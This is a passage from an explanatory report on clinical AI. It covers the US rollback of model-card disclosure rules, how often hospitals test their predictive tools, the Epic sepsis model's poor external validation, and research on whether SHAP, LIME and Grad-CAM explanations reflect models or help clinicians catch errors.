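ONC is withdrawing both requirements through a final rule called HTI-5, published on 28 October 2026. The change takes effect on 28 December, and the duty to disclose still applies until then. National Law Review's *ONC Finalizes a Significantly Narrower Rule for Health IT Certification* (2026) advises developers to check what they still owe under customer contracts, nondiscrimination laws and, where it applies, FDA regulation. ONC may return to AI oversight in its next rule, but according to Legal 500's *HTI-5 Promotes Deregulatory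 Certification Actions, Leaves Information Blocking Rules Untouched* (2026), it is unclear whether that would include new transparency requirements.

ONC gave its reasons in the proposal (Federal Register, 2025). Vendors had reported that most clinicians lacked the time or technical background to use the information. After most of a year, ONC knew of no public evidence that any doctor, nurse or administrator had opened, recorded or changed any of the 31 facts. It also knew of no case in which the rule had led a hospital to remove a poor algorithm or test one on local data. ONC had predicted savings of up to $3 billion over ten years from hospitals choosing more sensitive sepsis models, but it concluded that such benefits were not appearing. It also wanted to reduce the burden on vendors and follow a presidential order on removing barriers to AI.

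A purchasing committee that rejects a product after reading its model card has no reason to announce it, so the lack of public evidence doesn't show that committees ignore the cards. Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026), a personal essay, reports that a large majority of public comments opposed ONC's proposal to drop the model card requirement. Some opponents said ONC had the wrong readers in mind, because the cards were meant for hospitals' governance, purchasing and safety teams. The American Hospital Association asked ONC to keep the requirement, according to TechTarget's *Industry groups weigh in on HTI-5 proposed rule* (2026).

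A committee cannot easily compare two products if their vendors report different facts, and disclosure can reveal that a tool has had no external validation. But nobody has shown that the cards led hospitals to do more testing. From 28 December, a hospital that wants the same facts about a new tool will have to ask for them, preferably in the contract. A large hospital group can probably insist, but a small rural hospital may have to accept whatever the vendor offers.

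### How many hospitals test their tools

The main evidence comes from the American Hospital Association's yearly survey of hospital technology. *Current Use And Evaluation Of Artificial Intelligence And Predictive Models In US Hospitals* (Nong, Adler-Milstein and colleagues, 2025) analysed answers from 2,425 hospitals in the 2023 round. Of these hospitals, 65% used predictive models, and 79% of those users had models from the company that supplied their electronic records. Among the hospitals with models, 61% had evaluated them for accuracy on their own data and 44% had evaluated them for bias. About a quarter of all the hospitals were therefore using models without reporting a local test of accuracy.

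Hospitals were more likely to test their models if they built them themselves, belonged to a larger health system or had high operating margins. This is unfortunate because a hospital that buys its models knows less about them, so it needs a local test more. Poorer hospitals may also treat patients who differ from those in the training data, as the emergency departments in Houston did.

Newer figures look better. ONC's *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI* (2025), which used the 2024 round of the same survey, reports that 71% of hospitals had predictive AI. Of these, 82% reported evaluating it for accuracy and 74% for bias, and 79% reported evaluating it after it went into use. The increases are large for a single year. Hospitals may have improved, but some of the change could come from differences in how the two analyses counted an evaluation.

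Both sets of figures are self-reported by hospitals. A hospital that checked a dozen alerts and one that followed 10,000 patients might both say they had evaluated a model. The surveys also cannot show how many hospitals changed or rejected a tool because of their evaluations.

A hospital that has not formally tested an AI tool can still learn something from a record of what its staff correct. Nonalgorithmic describes a Medicare pilot in which AI helps decide whether the programme will pay for a treatment. In Texas, the software approved 62% of requests, and the figure rose to 84% after clinicians reviewed them, so the reviewers reversed more than half of the software's non-approvals. These were payment decisions, not diagnoses, but they show how much human review can change, and the changes could be counted only because someone recorded them.

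### The Epic Sepsis Model

Epic's first sepsis model is the best-known case of a clinical AI tool coming into wide use before much testing had been published. The company developed it using data from about 405,000 patient encounters at three health systems between 2013 and 2015. It offered the model to hospitals that already used its electronic records, so they could adopt it without dealing with a new supplier. Hundreds adopted it, although the FDA had not reviewed it and independent researchers had published very little about its accuracy.

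A University of Michigan team then compared the model's scores with patients' outcomes in 38,455 stays at the university's own hospital from December 2018 to October 2019 (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021, *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients*). Patients developed sepsis in 2,552 of those stays, or about 7%. The model's AUROC was 0.63, well below Epic's own figures.

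The team counted an alert whenever the score reached 6, a threshold within the range Epic recommended. The model would have flagged 6,971 stays, or 18% of the total, and 843 of those patients had sepsis. Staff would have had to assess about eight patients to find one with sepsis. The model missed another 1,709 patients, or 67% of all those with sepsis. Even correct alerts often came too late to add much, because doctors had promptly given antibiotics to all but 183 of the 843 patients.

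Epic disputed the result. It told reporters that the researchers had left out the tuning each hospital needs to do before using the model, and that a hospital must choose its own balance between missed cases and false alarms. With a different threshold, a hospital could have caught more cases, but only by accepting many more false alarms. Changing the threshold could not have raised the AUROC of 0.63, because the AUROC takes every threshold into account.

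*Improving Timeliness of Antibiotic Administration Using a Provider and Pharmacist Facing Sepsis Early Warning System in the Emergency Department Setting* (Tarabichi, Cheng and colleagues, 2022) reports a randomised trial in an emergency department at MetroHealth in Cleveland. For some of the 598 patients, staff saw the model's warnings and a pharmacist also received a notification. The median time to antibiotics was 2.3 hours for these patients and 3.0 hours for the others. A model that discriminates poorly can apparently still help if the right person receives the warning and can act on it. However, the benefit may have come as much from the pharmacist as from the model's score, and the trial took place at a single hospital system.

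*Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues, 2024) identified a different weakness, using data from about 77,000 hospital stays at Michigan. The AUROC was 0.87 when the analysis included scores from each patient's whole stay. It fell to 0.62 with only the scores from before the patient met the criteria for sepsis. With only the scores from before a doctor had ordered a blood culture, a test for infection in the blood, it was 0.53, hardly better than chance. Much of the model's apparent skill seems to have come from signs that doctors already suspected infection.

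When Epic revised the model in 2022, it advised hospitals to train the new version on their own patients' data before using it, the health news site STAT reported. In tests by Wong, Currey and colleagues, most of the new version's alerts were still false.

### Opacity or absent testing?

Opacity does not explain why hospitals failed to discover the problem sooner. The Michigan researchers found it without the formula, using the model's scores and patients' records, and every hospital that used the model had both. Epic also said that administrators at its customers' hospitals could see the full formula and its inputs. If so, the model was opaque to the nurse and the public but much less so to the people who switched it on. Those people still could not have learned from the formula that the AUROC at Michigan would be 0.63, because that also depended on Michigan's patients.

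As with the invented alert, a small sample of records would have been enough. If a model catches a third of septic patients, a hospital that checks the records of 50 septic patients will usually find that the model caught between 10 and 23. That estimate is rough, but it shows that a low score is no reason to delay a blood test.

Opacity made it harder to know what to test. Someone who knows that a doctor's orders raise the score will think to test how well the model performs before the doctor has ordered anything. A committee that knew nothing about the inputs might have calculated an AUROC of 0.87 and reasonably concluded the model was very good. Secrecy also kept outside researchers from examining the formula as soon as the model went on sale, when their criticism could have influenced more purchases.

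The lack of testing probably explains more of the failure than opacity does. If Epic had published the formula in 2018 but nobody had tested it, patients would have been little safer. Even with the formula secret, most hospitals would probably have noticed how many cases it missed if they had each compared a few months of scores with their own sepsis cases. Opacity helps explain why the failure extended even to those who did test, since they could be satisfied by the wrong figure.

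### England's inquiry into AI note-taking

England's Health Services Safety Investigations Body (HSSIB), which independently investigates risks to NHS patients, has found similar gaps in digital systems generally. In May 2026 it reported on the software hospitals use to prescribe drugs and record doses. According to Bird & Bird's *AI Scribes in the NHS* (2026), it found that national arrangements did not adequately oversee whether organisations complied with digital safety standards, and that formal reporting systems did not reliably capture or share safety lessons. Its recommendations included national minimum safety standards and better assurance when the NHS buys such software. A hospital that assumed compliance because a national standard existed would have made much the same mistake as one that took clearance for granted.

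On 6 August 2026 HSSIB opened an inquiry into ambient voice technology, which listens to a consultation and drafts the clinical notes or a letter. It did so because, according to its *The use of Ambient Voice Technology in hospitals*, hospitals are adopting the technology faster while its safety implications remain poorly understood, and national work has focused more on saving time than on risks to patients. HSSIB also saw signs that the processes for recognising and reporting AI-related incidents were too immature to give confidence that new risks would be spotted. It will examine how the technology has harmed or could harm patients in adult hospital care, and who believes they are accountable for its safety. It has not yet reached any conclusions about these products and expects to report in summer 2027.

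Whether an ambient voice tool counts as a medical device depends partly on whether a clinician is meant to review its output. HTN's *Investigation launches into use of ambient voice technology in hospitals* cites MHRA guidance that a product is not a medical device if its maker intends it only to transcribe, summarise, draft letters or suggest codes for a clinician to review. The MHRA advises users of such products to consider carefully what information and practices they need for safe use. Suppliers on NHS England's national registry certify themselves. One purchase in the Midlands covers 1,239 general practices and 15 NHS trusts, so family doctors there don't need a separate local process to obtain the software.

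A practice manager there could easily assume that the registry or the regional buyers had tested how often the software leaves out a symptom. Whatever they checked, the doctor still has to compare each note with the consultation, and she may have welcomed the software because it meant spending less time on notes. If the draft reads well but omits the patient's chest pain, she has to remember that the patient mentioned it.

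## Do heat maps and feature scores show how a model reached its result?

A vendor can make an opaque tool look easier to review by displaying what each result depended on. A sepsis score may come with a list of the measurements that raised it, and a chest X-ray result with a heat map over the part of the lung that supposedly mattered most. These post hoc explanations come either from feeding the model altered inputs and recording its outputs or from reading values inside the network.

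The list and the heat map are both forms of feature attribution, which gives each input a score for how much it contributed to a result. Many of the problems with these methods arise because "contributed" can mean several things. The best-known methods are SHAP and LIME, which work with almost any model, and Grad-CAM, which works with image networks.

### How SHAP divides up a risk

Lundberg and Lee (2017) introduced SHAP in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*. SHAP divides a model's prediction among its inputs using the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a payment among people who earned it together.

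Suppose the invented sepsis tool used only the patient's age and lactate, a substance that builds up in the blood when tissues are short of oxygen. For an elderly patient with high lactate, it predicts a 40% risk of sepsis. It would predict 10% with neither input, 20% with lactate alone and 15% with age alone. Together, the scores for age and lactate have to account for the rise of 30 percentage points from 10% to 40%.

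How much lactate adds depends on whether the tool receives it before or after the patient's age. SHAP calculates the amount for both orders and averages the two.

| Order | Lactate adds | Age adds |
|---|---|---|
| Lactate first | 10 points (10% to 20%) | 20 points (20% to 40%) |
| Age first | 25 points (15% to 40%) | 5 points (10% to 15%) |
| Average | 17.5 points | 12.5 points |

For a model with M inputs, the score of input i is

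φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (M − |S| − 1)! / M! ] × [ f(S with i) − f(S) ]

The sum runs over every set S of the other inputs, |S| is the number of inputs in the set, and f(S) is the model's prediction from only those inputs. The fraction is the share of all orders of the inputs in which exactly the members of S come before i. With two inputs, the fraction is always one half.

Lundberg and Lee showed that, among methods that explain a prediction by adding up scores, only SHAP has three properties. The scores add up exactly to the prediction, an absent input scores zero, and an input's score never falls when the model changes so that the input adds at least as much as before in every combination of inputs. This is a good reason to prefer SHAP to a rule chosen for convenience. However, these properties concern how to divide the prediction fairly among the inputs, which may not be what a doctor wants to know.

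A real model with 30 inputs has more than a billion possible sets of inputs, so the software usually estimates the scores from a sample of them. Most models also can't run with an input missing, so the software fills the gap with values from other patients. When it treats the inputs as independent, as is common, it may run the model on a patient with the lactate of someone in shock and the blood pressure of someone healthy. The training data may contain hardly any such patients, so the model's output may be little better than a guess, but the software still includes it in the average.

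### What a Shapley score leaves out

If the patient's lactate were normal, the predicted risk would fall by 25 points, from 40% to 15%. A doctor might wrongly read lactate's score of 17.5 points as the size of that fall. High lactate alone adds 10 points and old age alone adds 5. Another 15 points appear only when the patient is old and has high lactate, and Shapley's rule splits them equally between the two inputs. The display doesn't show that the inputs interact.

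The scores also depend on the baseline, which is the prediction the software starts from. "Neither input" really means that the software has substituted the values of some reference patient or group. Suppose for simplicity that it uses a single reference patient, who in the example above was younger and had normal lactate. The same tool and the same 40% prediction give quite different scores with other reference patients:

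| Reference patient | Starting risk | Lactate | Age |
|---|---|---|---|
| Younger, normal lactate | 10% | 17.5 | 12.5 |
| Same age, normal lactate | 15% | 25 | 0 |
| Younger, equally high lactate | 20% | 0 | 20 |

All three rows are correct. The second row compares the patient with other people of her age, so it attributes none of her result to age. If a hospital used its geriatric ward as the reference group, age would hardly matter in the explanations, and a doctor could easily conclude that the tool ignored age.

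A Shapley score describes the model's arithmetic, which may have little to do with cause and effect in the patient. Lactate, for example, is largely a sign of how ill she is. If a treatment cleared it from her blood without treating the infection, her predicted risk would fall, but she would probably be just as ill. A fully accurate display for Epic's first sepsis model could show antibiotics raising the risk score, although antibiotics treat the infection.

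The scores also don't show whether the prediction is right. They add up to the predicted 40% whether the patient's real risk is 40% or 4%. If the laboratory mixed up two blood samples, SHAP would attribute 17.5 points to another patient's lactate, and the explanation would show no sign of the error.

### How LIME and Grad-CAM work

*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME a year before SHAP, as a way to approximate any model's behaviour on cases similar to the one being explained. For the sepsis patient, LIME would generate several thousand variations of her record, with some entries changed or removed, and run the tool on each. It would then fit a weighted sum of a few inputs to the tool's answers, counting the variations most similar to her record most heavily. The weights in that sum are the explanation. For an image, LIME divides the picture into patches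 and greys out different combinations of them.

The approximation can be poor if the risk changes sharply near the patient's values, for example if the tool treats a lactate just over a limit very differently from one just under it. Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledged this and suggested giving users an estimate of how well the simple model fits. Someone also has to decide how similar a variation must be to count. Lundberg and Lee object that LIME makes such choices by rule of thumb, so its scores need not add up to the prediction. SHAP and LIME can therefore produce different explanations for the same result even when both are calculated correctly.

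*Grad-CAM* (Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues, 2016) introduced a method of the same name that makes a heat map from values inside the network. A typical image network passes a picture through many layers of small filters. By the last of these layers, the picture has become a stack of coarse grids, each recording where some pattern occurs. Grad-CAM measures how much the score for a label such as "pneumonia" would change if each value in a grid rose slightly, and averages these changes to get the grid's weight. It multiplies each grid by its weight, adds the grids together, sets negative values to zero and stretches the result over the original picture.

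Each step loses information. The original experiments used 14-by-14 grids, so the map cannot outline anything small. Setting negative values to zero removes the evidence against the label. The map also shows which area influenced the result but not why. Selvaraju and colleagues noted that it could locate the cat in a photograph without making clear why the network had called it a tiger cat. On a chest X-ray, heat over the upper right side might come from a collapsed lung or from the drain that a doctor had already inserted to treat it.

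### Do heat maps depend on what the network learned?

Early studies often judged heat maps by eye. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) proposed a stricter test. They replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, layer by layer, and compared the maps before and after. If a map reflects what the network learned, it should change a great deal when the weights are randomized. Grad-CAM's maps did change, but those from guided backpropagation, which produces sharp, detailed images, stayed almost the same. They looked much like the output of an edge detector, a simple program that traces outlines without training.

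In a second test, the team shuffled the labels of the training images, so the network could only memorise random labels. Guided backpropagation still highlighted plausible parts of the image. Adebayo and colleagues compare this to assigning diagnoses to CT scans at random. If a map stays the same after that, it cannot have explained how the scans relate to the diagnoses.

The results for X-rays were less clear. Arun, Gaw and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing the (Un)Trustworthiness of Saliency Maps for Localizing Abnormalities in Medical Imaging*, tried eight methods on two public collections. Five failed the random-weight test on images of pneumothorax (collapsed lung), and two failed it on images of pneumonia. This time guided backpropagation passed on both. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) offers a likely reason: the outcome depends on the task. On images built so that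 only one of several objects determined the label, ordinary and guided backpropagation both passed. One failure is therefore weak grounds for discarding a method, and a pass shows only that the map depends on the weights in some way.

A more direct test removes the parts of the image that the map marks as important and measures how far the network's score falls. In *Do Saliency Maps Fail Dense Breasts?*, Jaheen (2026) ran this test on 1,345 mammogram views that contained cancer. Removing the most highlighted pixels first lowered the score more than removing the least highlighted first in 94% to 99% of views. This is fairly good evidence that the maps carry information about the network, though comparing against the least highlighted pixels is a weak test.

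The outcome of such a test also depends on how the researcher removes the pixels. A black square doesn't normally appear on a scan, so the network may react to the square instead of to the loss of what it covers. Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (2026) examined this problem in *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, with seven methods and a network that classified breast MRI scans. They removed parts of each image in steps, starting with the most highlighted, and averaged the network's confidence along the way. A lower average means a better map. When they painted the parts black, the best map scored 0.346, almost the same as the 0.355 for a random order. When they instead cut the same parts out of the network's calculation, the best map scored 0.336 and a random order scored 0.512.

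The maps looked nearly worthless in the first version, but Poolpol and colleagues consider the second more reliable. Grad-CAM was among the best two methods in both. However, their network classified only 57% of the test cases correctly, and it is unclear whether the ranking would hold for a more accurate one.

### Do heat maps agree with radiologists?

Saporta, Gui and colleagues (2021), in *Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation*, compared seven heat-map methods with human readers on 10 findings. Two radiologists outlined each finding, and a separate group marked the same X-rays for comparison. A map scored a hit if its hottest point fell inside the outline. Grad-CAM was generally the best method, but its hit rate was on average 29% lower than the comparison group's, and 66% lower for lung lesions. It did worst on findings that were small, complex in shape or present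 in several places. The network recognised tubes, pacemakers and other devices almost perfectly, with an AUROC of 0.97, but the hottest point fell on the device only 36% of the time.

Heat maps may be even less reliable for three-dimensional scans. In *Medical slice transformer for improved diagnosis and explainability on 3D medical images*, a radiologist reviewed 150 Grad-CAM heat maps from a network that reads a whole scan at once. The radiologist judged that 37 highlighted the right slice and that none pointed to the core of the lesion.

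A map can also agree with radiologists because pneumonia tends to appear in similar places, so heat in the lower lungs will often look right whatever the network was doing. Arun and colleagues averaged all the pneumonia outlines in their training and validation images and used the resulting map for every patient. This fixed map scored 0.465 on a scale where 1 is perfect, beating seven of the eight methods; the best scored 0.519. A network trained specifically to locate pneumonia scored 0.596, and Arun and colleagues recommend that hospitals use this kind of network when they want to know where the disease is.

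The largest recent comparison found a similar gap. In *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026) trained two networks on X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) and tested them on images from NIH, Stanford and two hospitals in Hanoi. On the Stanford images, Grad-CAM's hottest point fell inside the outline for 57.5% of findings with the better network, compared with 88.8% for radiologists. Saporta and colleagues had used the same network design and the same set of outlines, so the Stanford result does not independently confirm theirs. The figures from the other sites are new and were lower, at 48.7% for NIH and 32.7% for Hanoi.

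All these comparisons measure whether a map looks plausible to a radiologist, not whether it faithfully shows what the network used. If a network relies on the wrong part of an image, a faithful map should disagree with the radiologist. Saporta and colleagues admit they can't easily tell whether the method or the network was at fault. Jaheen went further towards separating the two. Grad-CAM's hottest point fell on 44% of cancers in dense breasts and 58% in others. A large part of the gap arose because cancers in the dense breasts were more often clusters of tiny calcium specks, which the maps located less well. But when Jaheen painted over each cancer with surrounding tissue, the networks' scores also fell less in dense breasts. The networks were relying less on the cancer there, so some of the apparently bad maps may have been accurate.

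Studies that ask clinicians whether a map looks sensible have a further weakness if they include only maps from correct classifications. In *PulmoX-Net*, clinicians rated the plausibility of 100 chest X-ray maps at an average of 4.39 out of 5. The network had classified all 100 images correctly. The score would be reassuring only if maps for wrong classifications had scored lower, but the clinicians did not rate any of those.

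### Do explanations stay the same when little has changed?

Several research groups have altered images by amounts too small for a person to see and obtained very different heat maps. Poolpol and colleagues cite Dombrowski and colleagues, who could give a map almost any form while barely changing the network's output. These experiments show that an explanation can change without the result changing. They are weaker evidence of how often this happens in hospitals, because the researchers deliberately searched for the most damaging alterations, while the variations a scanner introduces are not selected for the damage they do.

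Even routine retraining can change a model's heat maps. Arun and colleagues trained the same network design twice from different random starting points and compared the maps on a scale from 0 to 1, where 1 means identical. For pneumothorax, the similarity ranged from 0.18 to 0.64 across the eight heat map methods. By comparison, the outlines from two networks trained to outline pneumothorax had a similarity of 0.98. The heat maps were more consistent for pneumonia, where the most consistent method scored 0.84.

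Low similarity does not prove that a map is unfaithful, because two equally accurate networks may rely on different evidence. But it means that a software update could change the apparent reasons for a tool's results without changing its accuracy. Radiologists would then have to relearn what a normal map looks like.

### Shortcuts that explanations have exposed

These methods have been most useful for finding shortcuts, where a model relies on a cue that accompanies the right answer in its training data but not reliably elsewhere. Ribeiro and colleagues give an example from outside medicine, a model that sorted online posts about atheism from posts about Christianity and was right 94% of the time on posts it had not seen. LIME showed that the model relied on words such as "Posting" and "Host". "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were about atheism. The accuracy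 test did not reveal this because the test posts came from the same collection.

The best-known medical case began in the 1990s, when researchers trained several models to predict which patients with pneumonia would die, so that low-risk patients could be treated at home. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana et al., 2015) reports that a neural network was the most accurate. But another model, which produced readable rules from the same data, had learned that asthma lowers the risk of death. Asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous, so hospitals often sent patients with asthma straight to intensive care, where the treatment worked so well that they died less often than other pneumonia patients. A tool that classed them as low-risk and sent them home would have denied them that treatment.

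The team decided not to use the neural network because it had probably learned the same pattern and might have learned others that nobody had noticed. Caruana and colleagues later trained a model that adds up a separate curve for each input, which let people see the asthma pattern and correct it.

An ordinary accuracy test would have missed this fault. The patients with asthma did die less often, so the prediction was correct for the hospitals' past patients and dangerous only if used to decide how to treat new ones. It took a doctor who knew about asthma to recognise the rule as absurd. In both cases people found the fault by reading a model simple enough to inspect, not through a post hoc explanation. Some researchers argue from this case that medicine should use only models that people can inspect.

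Heat maps helped researchers discover that some COVID-19 chest X-ray models relied partly on the letter "R". Researchers had assembled training images in a hurry, often taking the COVID-19 cases from one set of hospitals and the healthy patients from another, so a network could do well by recognising the hospital. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2021), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, found that such networks were almost perfect on new images from the same collections and much worse on images from elsewhere. Heat maps drew their attention to the lettering and the edges of the picture. They then used a second network to alter X-rays until the first network's verdict changed, and the alterations included the lettering.

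External validation showed that these models had a problem, and the heat maps helped the researchers find the cause. They could not have identified it from the fall in accuracy alone, because different scanners, sicker patients or many other factors could also have caused the fall. Without that fall, the maps might not have persuaded anyone, because some heat at the edge of an image is common and often harmless.

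### Can an explanation vouch for one patient's result?

A developer checking whether a network relies on shortcuts can use imperfect explanations. Suppose she looks at 200 heat maps and 40 of them are hottest on the letter "R". Some of those maps may be misleading, but the pattern is unlikely to be an accident, and she can check it by covering the letter and running the network again. A radiologist with one patient has one map and usually no way to rerun the network. She also needs to know whether this particular result is correct, which is a different question from whether the network relies on shortcuts.

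Chapagai and colleagues measured how strongly each heat map concentrated on the chest, compared with heat spread evenly over the whole image, and checked whether wrong results had less concentrated maps. Wrong results mostly did not. With the better network, about half to two-thirds of positive results were wrong, depending on the site, but fewer than 3% of all positive results had maps less concentrated on the chest than an even spread.

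The network's confidence was a better guide to whether a positive result was correct than how concentrated its heat map was. In Hanoi, 56.6% of the network's positive results were false. The share fell to 42.1% among the half with the highest confidence, but only to 50.3% among the half with the most concentrated maps. At NIH, the results with the most concentrated maps were false slightly more often than positive results overall (64.8% against 63.6%). A rule that combined the maps with confidence, set up at NIH, detected errors less well in Hanoi than confidence alone did.

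Part of the reason may be that Grad-CAM shows where the evidence for a score lies in the image and does not check the score independently. Chapagai and colleagues point out that, in networks that average their final grids before scoring, the full map adds up to the score, apart from fixed constants. A confident false alarm for pneumonia comes from something in the chest that resembles pneumonia, and the heat map will highlight that area.

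However, the study measured plausibility fairly crudely. A map that highlighted the wrong lung would have counted as well-concentrated, but a radiologist would have noticed the error at once. Radiologists were not asked to judge the maps, and they might have detected more errors than the calculation did. Clinicians do tend to like these displays. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues, 2026), a review of 51 studies, found that feature attributions were linked more often to better opinions of a tool than to better decisions.

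Some researchers want to give up on post hoc explanations for users. Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) argue in *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* that the methods are useful for debugging but describe how a model works, not how the world works. They add that if a simpler explanation matched the model completely, the model would no longer be a black box, so any explanation of a black box must be unfaithful or of unknown faithfulness. The first point is sound, as the lactate example illustrates. The second seems too strong, because an explanation can correctly answer a narrow question, such as how far the score falls when someone covers the letter "R", without reproducing the whole model. But few users on a ward will know which narrow question their display answers.

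A single heat map can still give a radiologist good grounds to disregard a result if it highlights lettering on the image or an area outside the patient's body. A map that highlights the expected area is much weaker evidence that the result is right, because right and wrong results both tend to produce such maps.

Heat maps are least useful for the cases a tool misses, because tools usually display them only with a positive result. At Stanford, with the thresholds set at NIH, the better network detected only 1 of 121 cases of oedema, or fluid in the lungs. Radiologists judging the tool by its heat maps would have seen a map for only one of those patients. The network still ranked patients with oedema above most of the others, so the problem was mainly the threshold, which a hospital could have reset after checking a sample of its own X-rays.

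## Do explanations help clinicians notice that a tool is wrong?

Even an imperfect heat map would be useful if it prompted a radiologist to look again when the result was wrong. Testing this requires experiments with clinicians. Researchers have run many such experiments on image-reading tools and risk scores, but few measured what clinicians did when the tool was wrong.

### What an experiment has to compare

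Average accuracy can mislead. Suppose a tool gives yes-or-no advice on 100 patients and is right about 80 of them. Without explanations, doctors follow 70% of its correct advice and 70% of its wrong advice. Explanations make the tool more convincing, so doctors follow 80% of each.

| | No explanation | Explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Correct advice followed (out of 80) | 56 | 64 |
| Wrong advice overridden (out of 20) | 6 | 4 |
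| Correct decisions (out of 100) | 62 | 68 |

With explanations, the doctors make more correct decisions but catch a third fewer of the tool's errors. The explanations make them more likely to follow the tool's advice and no better at telling good advice from bad. This raises their accuracy here because the tool is usually right. In any group of patients for whom the tool was wrong more than half the time, the same change would lower their accuracy.

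To tell whether explanations improve clinicians' judgement or just make them more likely to follow the tool, researchers need to show clinicians both correct and incorrect advice, each with and without an explanation. They also need to measure how well clinicians do unaided. Otherwise, they could blame over-reliance for a mistake the clinician would have made without the tool.

### Why reported trust cannot settle the question

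Many studies instead ask clinicians how much they trust the tool. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* (Strong, Rogers and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 140 studies. Of these, 57 measured trust, 41 of them through participants' own reports. A rise in trust is good if the tool is right but dangerous if it is wrong, so measuring trust alone reveals little about safety.

Even the effect on trust is inconsistent. *How Explainable Artificial Intelligence Can Increase or Decrease Clinicians' Trust in AI* (Rosenbacke, Melhus and colleagues, 2024) found ten studies that measured it among practising clinicians. Explanations increased trust in five studies and had no clear effect in three. In the other two, the effect varied with factors including the form of the explanation. Sample sizes ranged from 2 to 295 doctors, with one not clearly reported, and all ten studies had at least a moderate risk of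 bias. In the largest, doctors in Taiwan were more willing to trust and use AI if they thought its results were explainable, but people who already like a tool may also be more likely to call it explainable.

Two of the ten studies are more informative because they measured more than trust. In one, 41 doctors and pharmacists who prescribe or check chemotherapy were more inclined to accept a tool's recommendations when these were explained, but the explanations did not help them identify incorrect recommendations. The same researchers had earlier found that clinicians often skipped explanations, or looked in them for confirmation of what they already thought. In the other study, 223 doctors read chest X-rays with or without marks pointing to the abnormality. The marks improved accuracy among emergency and general hospital doctors, though not among radiologists, and did not make either group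 more confident. However, as the study's title indicates, the benefit came from correct advice.

### The JAMA experiment

In 2023 a University of Michigan team published an experiment in the medical journal JAMA that came close to the ideal design. Working online, 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants from 13 US states read short case descriptions, or vignettes, of patients in hospital with acute respiratory failure. Each vignette gave the patient's symptoms, examination findings, laboratory results and chest X-ray. For each patient, the clinicians separately judged how likely it was that pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (a lasting disease of the airways) were contributing.

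According to The Hospitalist, each clinician first assessed two patient vignettes without AI, then six with it, and finally one with advice from an imaginary colleague. Three of the six AI vignettes came with predictions from a standard model, and the other three with predictions from a model the team had deliberately biased. The team randomly assigned 231 clinicians to see only the predictions and 226 to also see heat maps on the X-rays.

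The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes one biased model that predicted a high likelihood of pneumonia for anyone aged 80 or over. Its heat maps highlighted irrelevant features such as low bone density, which is common in old people. The team meant the fault to be obvious, and lead researcher Sarah Jabbour told The Hospitalist that they had expected clinicians to notice it and stop relying on the predictions.

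Unaided, the clinicians got 73.0% of the assessments right. The table shows how far their accuracy rose or fell from that baseline.

| Advice | Without heat maps | With heat maps |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 points | +4.4 points |
| Biased model | −11.3 points | −9.1 points |

The biased advice seriously reduced clinicians' accuracy in both groups, mostly by leading them to diagnose conditions the patients did not have. Those who saw the heat maps did slightly better, but the estimated benefit of 2.3 points (calculated before rounding) had a 95% confidence interval from −2.7 to 7.2. The heat maps could therefore have recovered well over half of the lost accuracy or slightly increased the loss. The interval for the fall in accuracy with heat maps ran from 4.9 to 13.2 points, so they almost certainly did not restore clinicians' unaided accuracy.

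Later papers sometimes give only the 9.1-point fall. Afroogh and colleagues cite it just after claiming that explanations can impair people's ability to detect AI errors, and they omit the 11.3-point fall without explanations. They correctly add that the explanations failed to help clinicians recognise the bias. But a reader who sees only the first figure could easily conclude that explanations caused the harm. The best estimate is that the same advice did at least as much harm without explanations.

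Estimated accuracy was slightly higher with heat maps for both the standard and the biased model, although both differences were small enough to be chance. These results also do not fit the idea that heat maps simply made clinicians more likely to follow the model. In that case, accuracy should have risen with the standard model and fallen further with the biased one, as in the invented example.

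The heat maps probably helped so little partly because the clinicians did not know how to interpret them. According to AuntMinnie's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy*, 66.7% were unaware that AI could be systematically biased by patients' demographics, and only 31.6% had used a decision-support tool before. A clinician who doesn't know that a network can work out a patient's age from an X-ray may see heat over the bones and think the map is just imprecise. That would often be a reasonable guess, since a network can be right about a finding while its heat map highlights a different area.

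### Do clinicians look at the explanations?

In a small study, *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour*, Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2024) tracked where 19 intensive care doctors looked in a simulation room with a mannequin, a vital signs monitor and a researcher playing the nurse. Each doctor assessed a patient with sepsis and chose doses of fluid and of a drug that raises blood pressure. A screen then showed a safe or an unsafe recommendation, supposedly from an AI, with four kinds of explanation beside it. The doctor could then change the doses.

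The doctors looked at the AI screen more when the recommendation was unsafe, averaging 962 fixations (brief pauses of the gaze) compared with 704 when it was safe. Almost all of the extra fixations were on the recommendation itself. The explanations drew an average of 94 fixations in unsafe scenarios and 75 in safe ones, a difference the study was too small to confirm. The doctors seem to have noticed that something was wrong with the dose, but there was no clear sign that they turned to the explanations to find out what.

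The doctors still rated the explanations fairly highly, at 3.2 out of 4 for usefulness. Their ratings of the four kinds did not correlate with how much they had looked at each, which is another reason to be wary of self-reports, though a doctor may learn all she needs from a chart in one glance. The study also cannot show whether the explanations improved decisions, because every doctor saw them in every scenario.

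### What happens when the explanation is false?

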